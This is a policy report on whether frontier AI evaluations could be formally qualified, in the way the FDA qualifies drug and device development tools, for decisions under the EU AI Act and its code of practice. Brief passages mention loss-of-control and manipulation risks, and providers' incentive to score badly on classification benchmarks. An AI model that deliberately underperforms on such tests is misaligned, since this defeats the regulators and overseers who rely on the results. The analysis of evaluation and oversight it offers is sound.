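# Regulatory decisions for which frontier AI evaluations could be formally qualified

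## What formal qualification is, and what a decision must offer before a test can be qualified for it

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most capable AI models can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred virology questions or a series of practice computer systems to break into. In a red-team exercise, people spend days or weeks trying to get harmful behaviour out of the model. Researchers also run trials in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model's help and another group attempts it without, and the gap between the groups measures what the model added. The results of all these tests depend a good deal on the set-up. A model that gets ten attempts and good software tools will usually do better than the same model with one attempt and no tools, so two competent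 teams can test the same model for the same danger and get different results.

Legislators, regulators and AI developers have started to tie decisions to evaluations, or have proposed to, and each time somebody has to judge whether the test is good enough for that decision. Drug regulators have long had this problem with their own measuring tools. One of their answers is qualification, in which the regulator examines a tool once and publicly declares that anyone may rely on it for one stated purpose, called its context of use. No regulator qualifies a tool in general, so anyone who wants an AI evaluation qualified in the same way has to start by naming a decision it would serve, and some decisions suit qualification much better than others.

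### How the FDA qualifies a tool

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*, the agency ran a voluntary qualification programme for many years before Congress wrote one into law in December 2016, as section 507 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Drug development tools include biomarkers (measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood) and clinical outcome assessments, such as symptom questionnaires. The law also allows any other "method, material, or measure" that the agency finds useful.

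The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* defines qualification as a determination that a tool and its proposed context of use "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application" in drug development and regulatory review. It defines context of use as "the circumstances under which the drug development tool is to be used" in that work. A tool is therefore qualified only for a particular use. If a blood test is qualified for choosing which patients enter a trial, that qualification does not extend to using the test to show that the drug worked. To have a "specific interpretation," a tool must give consistent readings, and people must agree on what those readings mean.

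The applicant, which may be a single drug company or a consortium, makes three submissions to the FDA: a letter of intent, a qualification plan, and a full qualification package with the evidence. The FDA must accept each of the first two before the applicant can send the next. It then reviews the full package and decides on its scientific merit. The FDA can decline a submission at any stage, but this does not count as a final ruling against the tool. *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, gives the FDA's target times for the three reviews as three, six and ten months, a total of nineteen months plus the time the applicant needs to gather the evidence.

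In return, any person may use the tool within its context of use to support a drug application. The FDA's *Drug Development Tools Qualification Programs* adds that the agency generally need not reconsider the tool's suitability for each application. Companies can still use an unqualified tool, which the FDA will judge as part of their application. Qualification does not change the standards of evidence for approving the drug itself under section 507.

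The process is also unusually public. The FDA must post the submissions, including the data in them, along with its decisions, summary reviews and any withdrawals. In 2019 Congress added an exception for tools that may support medical countermeasures, such as those against epidemics. The agency can withhold information about these tools that has a significant potential to affect national security, but it must acknowledge on its website that it has done so. An authority that qualified tests of dangerous AI capabilities would probably want a similar exception, since the test questions can themselves be hazardous.

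Few tools have been qualified. The FDA (2026) counted 151 drug-tool projects in development on 1 January 2026, 129 of them still at the letter-of-intent stage, and 20 tools qualified to date. In Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a working group made up largely of people from drug and biotechnology companies reported that 8 of the 61 biomarker programmes that had entered by July 2025 had reached qualification. The group also reported that companies are unsure whether the FDA staff who review individual drugs will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for further justification. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* records regulators' reply to complaints about uneven review, which is that outcomes may differ because the disease, the product or the stakes differ, even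 when reviewers are consistent. That may well be right in many cases, but if companies expect to have to justify a qualified biomarker again anyway, they have little reason to spend years getting it qualified.

### One context-of-use statement, phrase by phrase

The FDA runs a related programme for medical devices, based on agency guidance. It has two phases, a proposal and then a package of evidence. *MDDT Proposal* (Gallas, Amgad and colleagues, 2019) proposed a dataset to the programme for testing AI algorithms that read microscope slides of breast cancer. Several members of the team, including its leader, worked at the FDA.

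Immune cells called lymphocytes often move into a tumour. In some breast cancers, a high density of them in the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells, is associated with better survival. Pathologists estimate that density by eye. Algorithms can estimate it too, but checking an algorithm requires a set of correct answers. Without a shared dataset, each company would have to find its own slides and recruit its own pathologists. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to create one for everyone, and proposes a three-sentence context of use. Its main phrases serve the following purposes.

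- "a tool to be used to assess the accuracy of algorithms". This settles the question, which is how close an algorithm's numbers come to the right ones. Whether pathologists do better work with the algorithm's help is a separate matter and needs a separate study, in which they read cases with and without it.
- "that quantify the density of stromal tumor infiltrating lymphocytes". These are the subjects of the test. Density here means the area that the lymphocytes occupy divided by the area of the stroma. An algorithm that finds tumours or grades them falls outside.
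- "a dataset of slides, digital whole slide images, and annotations". This is what the tool consists of. The 2019 wording also took in a statistical analysis plan and the software to run it, which seems the better choice, because two companies with the same slides and different statistics could report different accuracies.
- "compiled by pathologists using microscopes". The right answers are expert opinions. Nobody checks them against what later happened to the patients.
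- "breast cancer needle core biopsies". Tissue from surgery is out, and so are other cancers, even though doctors are starting to score lymphocytes in several of them. The statement goes on to specify the stain, which narrows the use again.

A statement for an AI evaluation would likewise specify the capability, the kind of model, the tasks and scoring, the source of the reference answers, and the test conditions, such as the tools and number of attempts the model gets.

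The 2020 statement does not give the tool's role in regulatory evaluation. Under the FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), a complete context of use includes that role, as well as who uses the tool, the phase of development it belongs to, and its limits. Gallas and colleagues explained the role: a company would put its results in the analytical validation part of a device submission, and FDA reviewers could then skip the study design and look only at the performance. The FDA's decision is whether the algorithm may go on sale. Neither the 2020 statement nor the explanation by Gallas and colleagues sets a pass mark. The dataset would have measured an algorithm's accuracy, but the FDA would still have had to decide what level of accuracy was sufficient.

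### What became of the dataset

For the pilot study, the team marked ten regions on each of 64 slides. Dudgeon and colleagues report that 19 pathologists made 1,645 evaluations in the first round and disagreed noticeably. *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* (Elfer, Dudgeon and colleagues, 2022) quantifies that disagreement after 29 pathologists had taken part. Where the average density was 10% or less, estimates for the same region differed by about 4 percentage points (root mean square, a kind of typical gap). Where it was above 40%, they differed by about 26. An algorithm whose estimate for such a region is 26 points away from one pathologist's may therefore be doing no worse than a second pathologist would.

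One could average the pathologists and treat the average as the truth, but that hides the disagreement. Dudgeon and colleagues preferred to score an algorithm by

$$MSE = E\left[(Y_{kl} - X_{jkl})^2\right],$$

where $Y_{kl}$ is the algorithm's density for region $l$ of case $k$, $X_{jkl}$ is pathologist $j$'s density for the same region, and the expectation runs over pathologists, cases and regions. On this measure an algorithm that hit the pathologists' average exactly would still get a score above zero, equal to the variance among the pathologists. The noise in the reference standard sets a floor.

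*Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations for Artificial Intelligence Models* (Elfer et al., 2024) reports that the larger, pivotal study began in June 2023. In *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations*, the team still planned to submit the dataset for qualification, and the same plan appears on the project's undated web page, run by FDA scientists. Then, on 1 May 2026, the agency released the pilot data in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, as material for developing statistical methods. According to the entry, the final dataset will be released in the same form, but there is no mention of qualification or explanation for the change. The FDA warns that it has not qualified the tools in this catalog or evaluated their suitability for any specific context of use. A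 company can still use the data in a submission, but it has to justify them itself, which is the work the project was meant to spare companies. The FDA's list of qualified tools, in *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, had 21 entries up to February 2026, and the dataset is not one of them.

The FDA did qualify a different test set for algorithms, in March 2024. It comes from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) and tests software that raises the alarm when an intensive-care patient's heart goes into one of three lethal rhythms. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes recordings from 5,319 patients over 19 months. Companies never see the recordings. They upload their algorithm, a centre at the university runs it, and they get back a report. Nurse scientists labelled most of the events, and a second expert team handled the cases on which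 they could not agree. The context of use is limited to adults, three types of intensive care unit and the three rhythms. It also gives the result a specific role as non-clinical test data in a regulatory submission.

The FDA qualified the database with two documented limits. It holds only 32 episodes of ventricular fibrillation, the rarest of the three rhythms, so missing a single episode lowers an algorithm's detection rate by about three percentage points. The university also estimates that its labellers found 6,568 episodes of the most common rhythm but missed up to 400 others, and when an algorithm correctly detects one of the missed episodes, the detection is scored as a false alarm.

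### Six conditions for a decision

Neither of these test sets concerns frontier AI, and none of the 21 tools on the FDA's medical device list is an evaluation of a frontier model. The six conditions below are inferred from how the FDA's programmes work and where they struggle. The FDA does not publish them as a list, and using them to match AI evaluations with regulatory decisions is this report's own analysis rather than existing practice.

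1. *A named decision-maker.* Qualification amounts to a promise about what some reviewer will accept, so there has to be a reviewer. At the FDA the agency that makes the promise also reviews the products, and even there companies doubt that one part of the agency will honour what another has declared. If nobody in particular makes the decision, a seal of approval on the test may be pleasant to have, but no one has undertaken to act on it.

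2. *A consequence.* It is impossible to say how good a test must be without knowing what happens when it is wrong. The FDA ties the amount of evidence it wants to the context of use, and weighs how severe the harm would be if a decision rested on a tool's mistaken reading. An AI evaluation that merely prompts a closer look at a model can get by with error rates that would be intolerable in one that keeps the model off the market. With no consequence attached, there is no way to set the standard of evidence, and not much reason for anyone to pay for meeting it.

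3. *A result on which the decision turns.* Some different result has to be capable of changing the outcome. This is weaker than saying that the test must settle the matter alone. FDA reviewers look at a qualified tool's output together with all the other evidence, and the agency warns that a report from the heart-rhythm database may not be sufficient validation by itself. But suppose a law sorts AI models purely by how much computation went into training them. A capability test could then be excellent and still have no bearing on the answer, and qualifying it for that decision would be wasted effort.

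4. *Repeated use, across models or developers.* Qualification is a fixed cost that pays off through reuse. If a case-by-case look at a test costs $c$ each time, and qualifying it costs $Q$ once, then qualification is worthwhile only when the number of uses $n$ is large enough that $nc > Q$ (with upkeep counted in $Q$). The FDA accordingly considers tools with the potential to serve more than one drug programme. Few companies build frontier models, which looks bad for $n$, but each of them releases models repeatedly and several authorities may want the same test. The harder limit on $n$ is how long the test stays useful.

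5. *An outcome or reference standard to validate against.* Someone has to be able to show that the test's readings track the thing people care about. The pathologists' estimates and the nurses' labels played that part in the two medical datasets, imperfectly in both. For dangerous AI capabilities the natural outcome would be actual harm, and nobody wants to collect a large sample of that. Drug law has a category for this predicament, the surrogate endpoint: a measure that is not itself the clinical benefit but is known to predict it, or is reasonably likely to. Most tests of dangerous capability are surrogates in this sense. Evaluators can compare them with expert performance or with trials on human participants, and a decision for which even such a stand-in is missing offers nothing to qualify a test against.

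6. *A way to revise or withdraw the test.* The FDA can rescind or modify a qualification when new information undermines it, after offering the applicant a meeting. The heart-rhythm database shows why this power matters. The standards it improves on rely on recordings from the 1970s that have been public for decades, and the FDA's summary raises the worry that developers may have tuned their algorithms to them. AI evaluations age faster. Test questions leak into training data, scores bunch up near the maximum until they no longer separate one model from another, and better prompting uncovers abilities that earlier testers missed. The power to revise is of limited use if each revision takes as long as the first review, and on the FDA's target of nineteen months a benchmark could easily be obsolete before its qualification came through.

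## Classifying a model as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act

Benchmarks already have a legal role in deciding whether a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. General-purpose models are those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk means large-scale risk to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and by definition it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The provider of a model with systemic risk has extra duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models belong in this class, and its AI Office supervises them. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce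 these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

### How a model enters the class

*Article 51* sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the European Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act does not name any benchmarks for point (a), but a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, without any test result, if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

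Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers can often tell before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, place the burden of proof on the provider, which should submit the model's actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the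 case. The provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has the risks they are meant to control.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, or one below the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. ("Qualified" here is unrelated to the qualification of tests.) Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions of Article 51. Oddly, the designation rule in Article 52 refers only to the first of these grounds, although Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to flag models that may need classifying. A high benchmark score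 on its own fits the Article 51 ground better, so a panel that wanted a designation would be wise to connect the score to a specific risk.

Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later. Article 52 gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria, and not to those whose models crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments against classification were rejected.

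The Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far. Its guidance for providers explains how to file notifications and reassessment requests but announces no designation. The Commission also does not seem to have changed the threshold or added benchmarks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Article 51 still has the 10^25 threshold in the Commission's text as consolidated on 27 July.

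### What the Commission weighs in a designation

To designate a model on grounds of equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The compliance firm Prighter reproduces part of the annex in *Annex XIII*.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Could an evaluation supply it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No. The provider's records show it. |
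| (b) Quality or size of the training data | No, except for indirect hints about quality. |
| (c) Training computation, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy | No. It comes from hardware records or an estimate. |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each | Partly. Tests could locate the thresholds. |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Yes, though which tools a model has is a fact about its set-up. |
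| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No. |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No. |

An evaluation can therefore fully inform only one criterion and partly inform another. Its role could still be large, because the Annex sets no weights and the European Commission has said in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Reach could also be decisive, and capability tests don't measure it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that proposes user numbers as a key indicator.

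### A benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

The reach study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in 2025. Outside experts wrote the studies, which do not state the Commission's position. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the closest of the six to point (a) of Article 51 and sets out a test that could give a yes-or-no answer.

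They ran 33 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The leading combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and they read it as general capability. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it comes to

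$$S = 2.60\,x_{\text{MMLU-Pro}} + 3.27\,x_{\text{GPQA}} + 2.30\,x_{\text{MATH}} + 1.98\,x_{\text{HumanEval}} - 5.25.$$

To turn this into a decision, the regulator picks a reference model it considers borderline. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, serves as an illustration here. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, which makes $S$ about 0.99. Any model with an $S$ at least that high would have high-impact capabilities.

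Under the study's proposal, not every model would take every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5 could skip the remaining tests. Only the other models would go on to the more expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning problems. These percentages are illustrative. The choice of reference model matters much more, and the study leaves it to the regulator because it is partly a matter of law and policy.

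### Three places where a qualified test could enter

**Designating a model below the compute threshold.** The Commission might need to do this for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of its training data, and the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold, so the compute presumption does not apply. But the model scored 1.83 in the table by Hobbhahn and colleagues, far above GPT-4o. If the Commission had a qualified test of this kind, it could use the score as evidence under criterion (e) without first having to defend the test.

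A test could also help find models that providers should have notified to the Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), from the same collection, suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their providers report.

Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold, yet the model scored only 0.52. On these illustrative numbers, Meta would have had a decent argument for rebutting the presumption that its model had high-impact capabilities.

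A provider has to submit its arguments with the notification, which may be due before it has a trained model to test. It can then send only a forecast of the benchmark results. Qualifying the benchmark would not help much in that case, because the Commission would also need to trust the forecasting method, and Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves call predicting capabilities from scaling trends "still elusive".

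Providers would also have a reason to score badly. The study proposes forbidding training on the test questions and letting the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the same methods. It also predicts that companies will worry about their reputation, although a company could presumably show customers one result and the Commission another. Having an outside body run the test on hidden data, as with the heart-rhythm database, looks safer.

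**Adding benchmarks through a delegated act.** A delegated act is legislation that the Commission writes itself, under a power the Act gives it. Article 51 requires the Commission to use this power, when necessary, to adjust the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. Of the three places, this is the most like FDA qualification, because everyone could read in advance which tests count and for what purpose.

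It may also be the furthest off. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an MLex news report on an internal Commission note. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

### What a strong predictor would have to predict

Under *Recital 111*, which explains part of the Act's reasoning, thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This is a high standard for any test used to classify a model, and predicting each of the three needs its own kind of validation.

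Generality is perhaps the easiest property for which to qualify an evaluation. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring a model in several cognitive domains, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the results into one measure. One could check whether a simpler set of benchmarks tracks that measure, but someone would still have to show that the measure itself accurately reflects generality.

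Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the robustness of their ranking of models by capability. They dropped one benchmark at a time and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores, tau was 0.97. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, but called the analysis preliminary.

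Those are good numbers for a ranking, but the Commission would have to put a model on one side of a line, and a ranking of 33 models can be very stable while the two or three next to the line keep changing places. Mistral Large, a French model, scored 0.94, just under the cut-off of 0.99. Getting 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have put it over. With the study's own weights, noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves the total by about

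$$0.025 \times \sqrt{2.60^2 + 3.27^2 + 2.30^2 + 1.98^2} \approx 0.13,$$

which is more than twice Mistral's distance from the line. If the cut-off stays fixed and the errors are independent, Mistral Large lands on the wrong side about one time in three. The study considers 2.5 points a large error, and repeated runs would shrink it. Still, a qualification package ought to report how often borderline models switch sides, and perhaps define a grey zone in which the score settles nothing.

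Errors in running the tests can be much larger than that. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model and one of the strongest of its time, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its token limit before giving an answer. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% on the hard mathematics problems, level with OpenAI's o1-preview. That is hard to believe, and the study says that its data have "many known failures", that it filled in some missing scores statistically, and that the exercise is only a proof of concept. But a regulator that had relied on the R1 result would have missed a very capable model, so the context of use has to specify the token limit as well as the questions.

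None of these checks tests prediction in the ordinary sense. That would require fixing the test and the cut-off, applying them to new models on release, and later checking whether the models above the cut-off could do important things that the others could not. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. But that takes time, and the study suggested in 2025 that HumanEval might already have stopped separating the newest models. It recommended reviewing benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

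Systemic risk is the hardest of the three to validate against. Erben and colleagues write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". A general-capability score would therefore be a surrogate with little evidence so far linking it to that risk.

But compute does not meet the standard either. Erben and colleagues review evidence that more training compute clearly correlates with better next-token prediction, but only weakly with average performance across many tasks, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Legislators wrote compute into the Act as the trigger without having to validate it first. Requiring a benchmark to predict systemic risk before anyone may use it would favour compute for no good reason. A fairer and more practical requirement would be that the benchmark beat compute at predicting how independent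 experts later judge the same models.

### Adding safety benchmarks to the trigger

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a third study from the Joint Research Centre's collection, Vanschoren (2025) starts from the problem that even a good measure of general capability can miss a model that is unusually good at something dangerous. A model might be mediocre on general benchmarks and still help people carry out cyberattacks, and a very capable model need not be especially risky. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and tendencies.

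Because safety testing is expensive, it would be divided into two tiers. Tier 1 would test every general-purpose model with relatively cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that score below a threshold and raise no red flags would generally be exempt from further testing. Tier 2 would cover models above the threshold and any model meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. It would consist of targeted tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and decide what counts as a red flag.

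The tiers keep costs down, but they don't fully serve their purpose because they could miss a model that is weak in general and unusually good at biology. Such a model would fall below the minimum in Tier 1, where the only dangers tested are manipulation and loss of control. Unless its maker intended it for a high-risk field, nobody would run the biology test. Adding a short screen for biological and cyber skills to Tier 1 would close most of this gap at modest cost.

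Vanschoren finds that capability benchmarks are fairly mature, while safety benchmarks are mostly at an early stage, cover little, and lack common standards. Cybersecurity is the exception, a "quite mature" field, whereas tests for manipulation and loss of control are only beginning. A survey cited in the study lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are very narrow, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren also thinks that fixed benchmarks will miss some dangers and that human red-teamers remain essential. These findings support funding better tests, but not yet qualifying most of the existing ones. Cybersecurity tests are the most likely candidates for qualification.

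AILuminate, one of the benchmarks Vanschoren discusses, also faces a legal obstacle. It measures how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal content. Good resistance is largely the result of safeguards, and under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards are not a reason to take a model out of the class. A bad score could therefore help to bring a model into the class, but a good score would not be grounds for removing it. Classifying a generally weak model might still be difficult, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to argue that the model had an equivalent impact. The study does not settle whether either trigger should be enough or a model must meet both, which a context-of-use statement would have to specify.

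### Compute or capability

The reasons for keeping compute as the trigger are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against hardware records, and because it tracks cost, the burden falls on well-funded companies. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues, argues for these reasons that compute is the best metric for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Benchmarks can't be used until there is a model to test. They also change constantly, which makes it hard for companies to know whether their models will be classified as having systemic risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, raises this point about legal certainty and supports compute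 "for now", alongside a capability-based alternative.

Critics say the threshold fails in two different ways. One is that it catches too many models. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about a year and a half. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

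The threshold also misses capable models. Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also cites distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Some recent models also gain much of their ability from extra computation when they answer a question, which the training total does not include.

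Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold to 10^26 so that the AI Office can concentrate on perhaps the ten or twenty most advanced models. A model like Llama 3.1 405B would then no longer be presumed to have systemic risk, so nobody would have to validate a test to rebut that presumption. But the threshold would also miss more dangerous models, and the Commission would have to designate those between 10^25 and 10^26 individually. Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold partly because the Commission has this power, but the power is of little use without an agreed way to tell which models below the threshold need designation. The best arrangement is therefore probably to keep compute as the first filter and qualify a capability test for the models it misses, which would become more useful as the threshold rises.

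### A context of use, and the six conditions

For that purpose, a context-of-use statement might read:

> The Commission may rely on scores from a named set of general-capability tasks when it decides whether to designate a general-purpose AI model under Article 52. The scores may serve as evidence under criterion (e) of Annex XIII that the model has capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This use is limited to text-based models trained with no more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office runs the current version of the tasks on the trained model, with stated tools, attempts and token limits.

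There is a *named decision-maker*, the Commission, and it might also end up qualifying the test.

The *consequence* is definite but limited. A provider whose model is wrongly designated loses money and at least six months, while if a powerful model is wrongly left out, its provider avoids the extra duties. Neither mistake by itself takes a model off the market or puts one on it, so a moderate error rate would be tolerable.

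The test result would only partly determine the Commission's decision. A high score could persuade the Commission to designate a model, but it must also weigh the other six criteria, and the Act does not oblige it to designate any model because of its capabilities. The result would matter more if providers could also use the test to rebut the presumption that their model has systemic risk, provided that the model existed by the time of the notification.

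*Repeated use* depends on how many models are below the threshold but close to the frontier in ability. The Commission apparently has not yet designated any model, so a test qualified only for designation might not justify its cost. The cost would be spread over more uses if the test also served for rebuttals and providers could check their own models with it.

The *reference standard* is the weakest point. Comparing the score with later expert judgements of the same models is feasible and would cover capabilities, but no comparable standard exists for systemic risk.

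*Revision* of the test is legally possible, but it would be slower if a delegated act listed the benchmarks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would then have three months to object to each change and could extend that to six, which would make it hard to update the list every six months. The Commission needs no delegated act to designate a model, so for designations it could replace tasks that are no longer useful as soon as it had evidence for a new set. The cut-off would also have to change, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and each new frontier model can raise the required level even if the test stays the same.

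## Judging risk acceptable under the EU code of practice, and the Commission's power to check

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a model in the systemic-risk class to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. A separate point of the same article requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it could do badly even if it evaluated the model well.

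### What "standardised" could mean today

The Act names no protocols, and there seems to be no official European standard for testing general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the standards now being prepared cover high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not on testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

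That leaves providers some room to interpret "standardised". A public benchmark is standardised in the ordinary sense, and a company's own procedure might also count if the company has documented it well enough for others to repeat.

The code of practice fits the second reading better. It is a voluntary document, drafted by independent experts and endorsed by the Commission, that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a quality standard for evaluations rather than listing approved tests. An evaluation needs internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result indicates how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility. Using shared evaluation standards is one of several ways to show reproducibility.

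The code's glossary also makes it hard for a test to be both "standardised" and "state of the art". It defines best practice as what providers accept as the best methods at a given time, and the state of the art as research and technology that goes beyond best practice. On a literal reading, a test that every provider had adopted would no longer be state of the art. The glossary applies to the code, not the Act, and a court would probably read the two together more sensibly. But a company that ran only a qualified test might still fall short of the code, so such a test would work better as a required minimum than as the whole evaluation.

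### One model through the code

A company that has signed the code and is preparing a new model needs a safety framework that sets out how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. It must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. During development, it runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

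Under Measure 2.1, the company then identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. It has to include four "specified systemic risks" in any case:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- *Loss of control*: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
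- *Cyber offence*: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For the biological risk, for example, the company writes scenarios for how the harm might come about, and Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The company chooses the methods. The code's examples include question sets, red-teaming and trials with human participants ("human uplift studies"). Measure 3.2 also requires some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

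Appendix 3 also requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, if necessary by training it further or giving it better tools. Testers should have enough time and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the company cannot find suitable ones despite an early search or the model qualifies for the relief described below.

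After the tests, the company models how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. Measure 3.4 allows this estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate". Even if a test's error rates were carefully measured, the estimate could therefore lose most of that precision.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to judge each of the four named risks against risk tiers that it sets, "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be "measurable", and there must be "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". Companies can reuse the capability thresholds from their own safety frameworks. A biological tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. The company must also add a safety margin, in case its testers missed abilities, the model improves later, or people get around the safeguards. It chooses the tiers and the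 margin, but must justify both.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it has to restrict or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. A model that reaches a tier can still be released if the company concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Even a very good capability test is therefore not enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable, and the company needs other tests to show that the safeguards hold.

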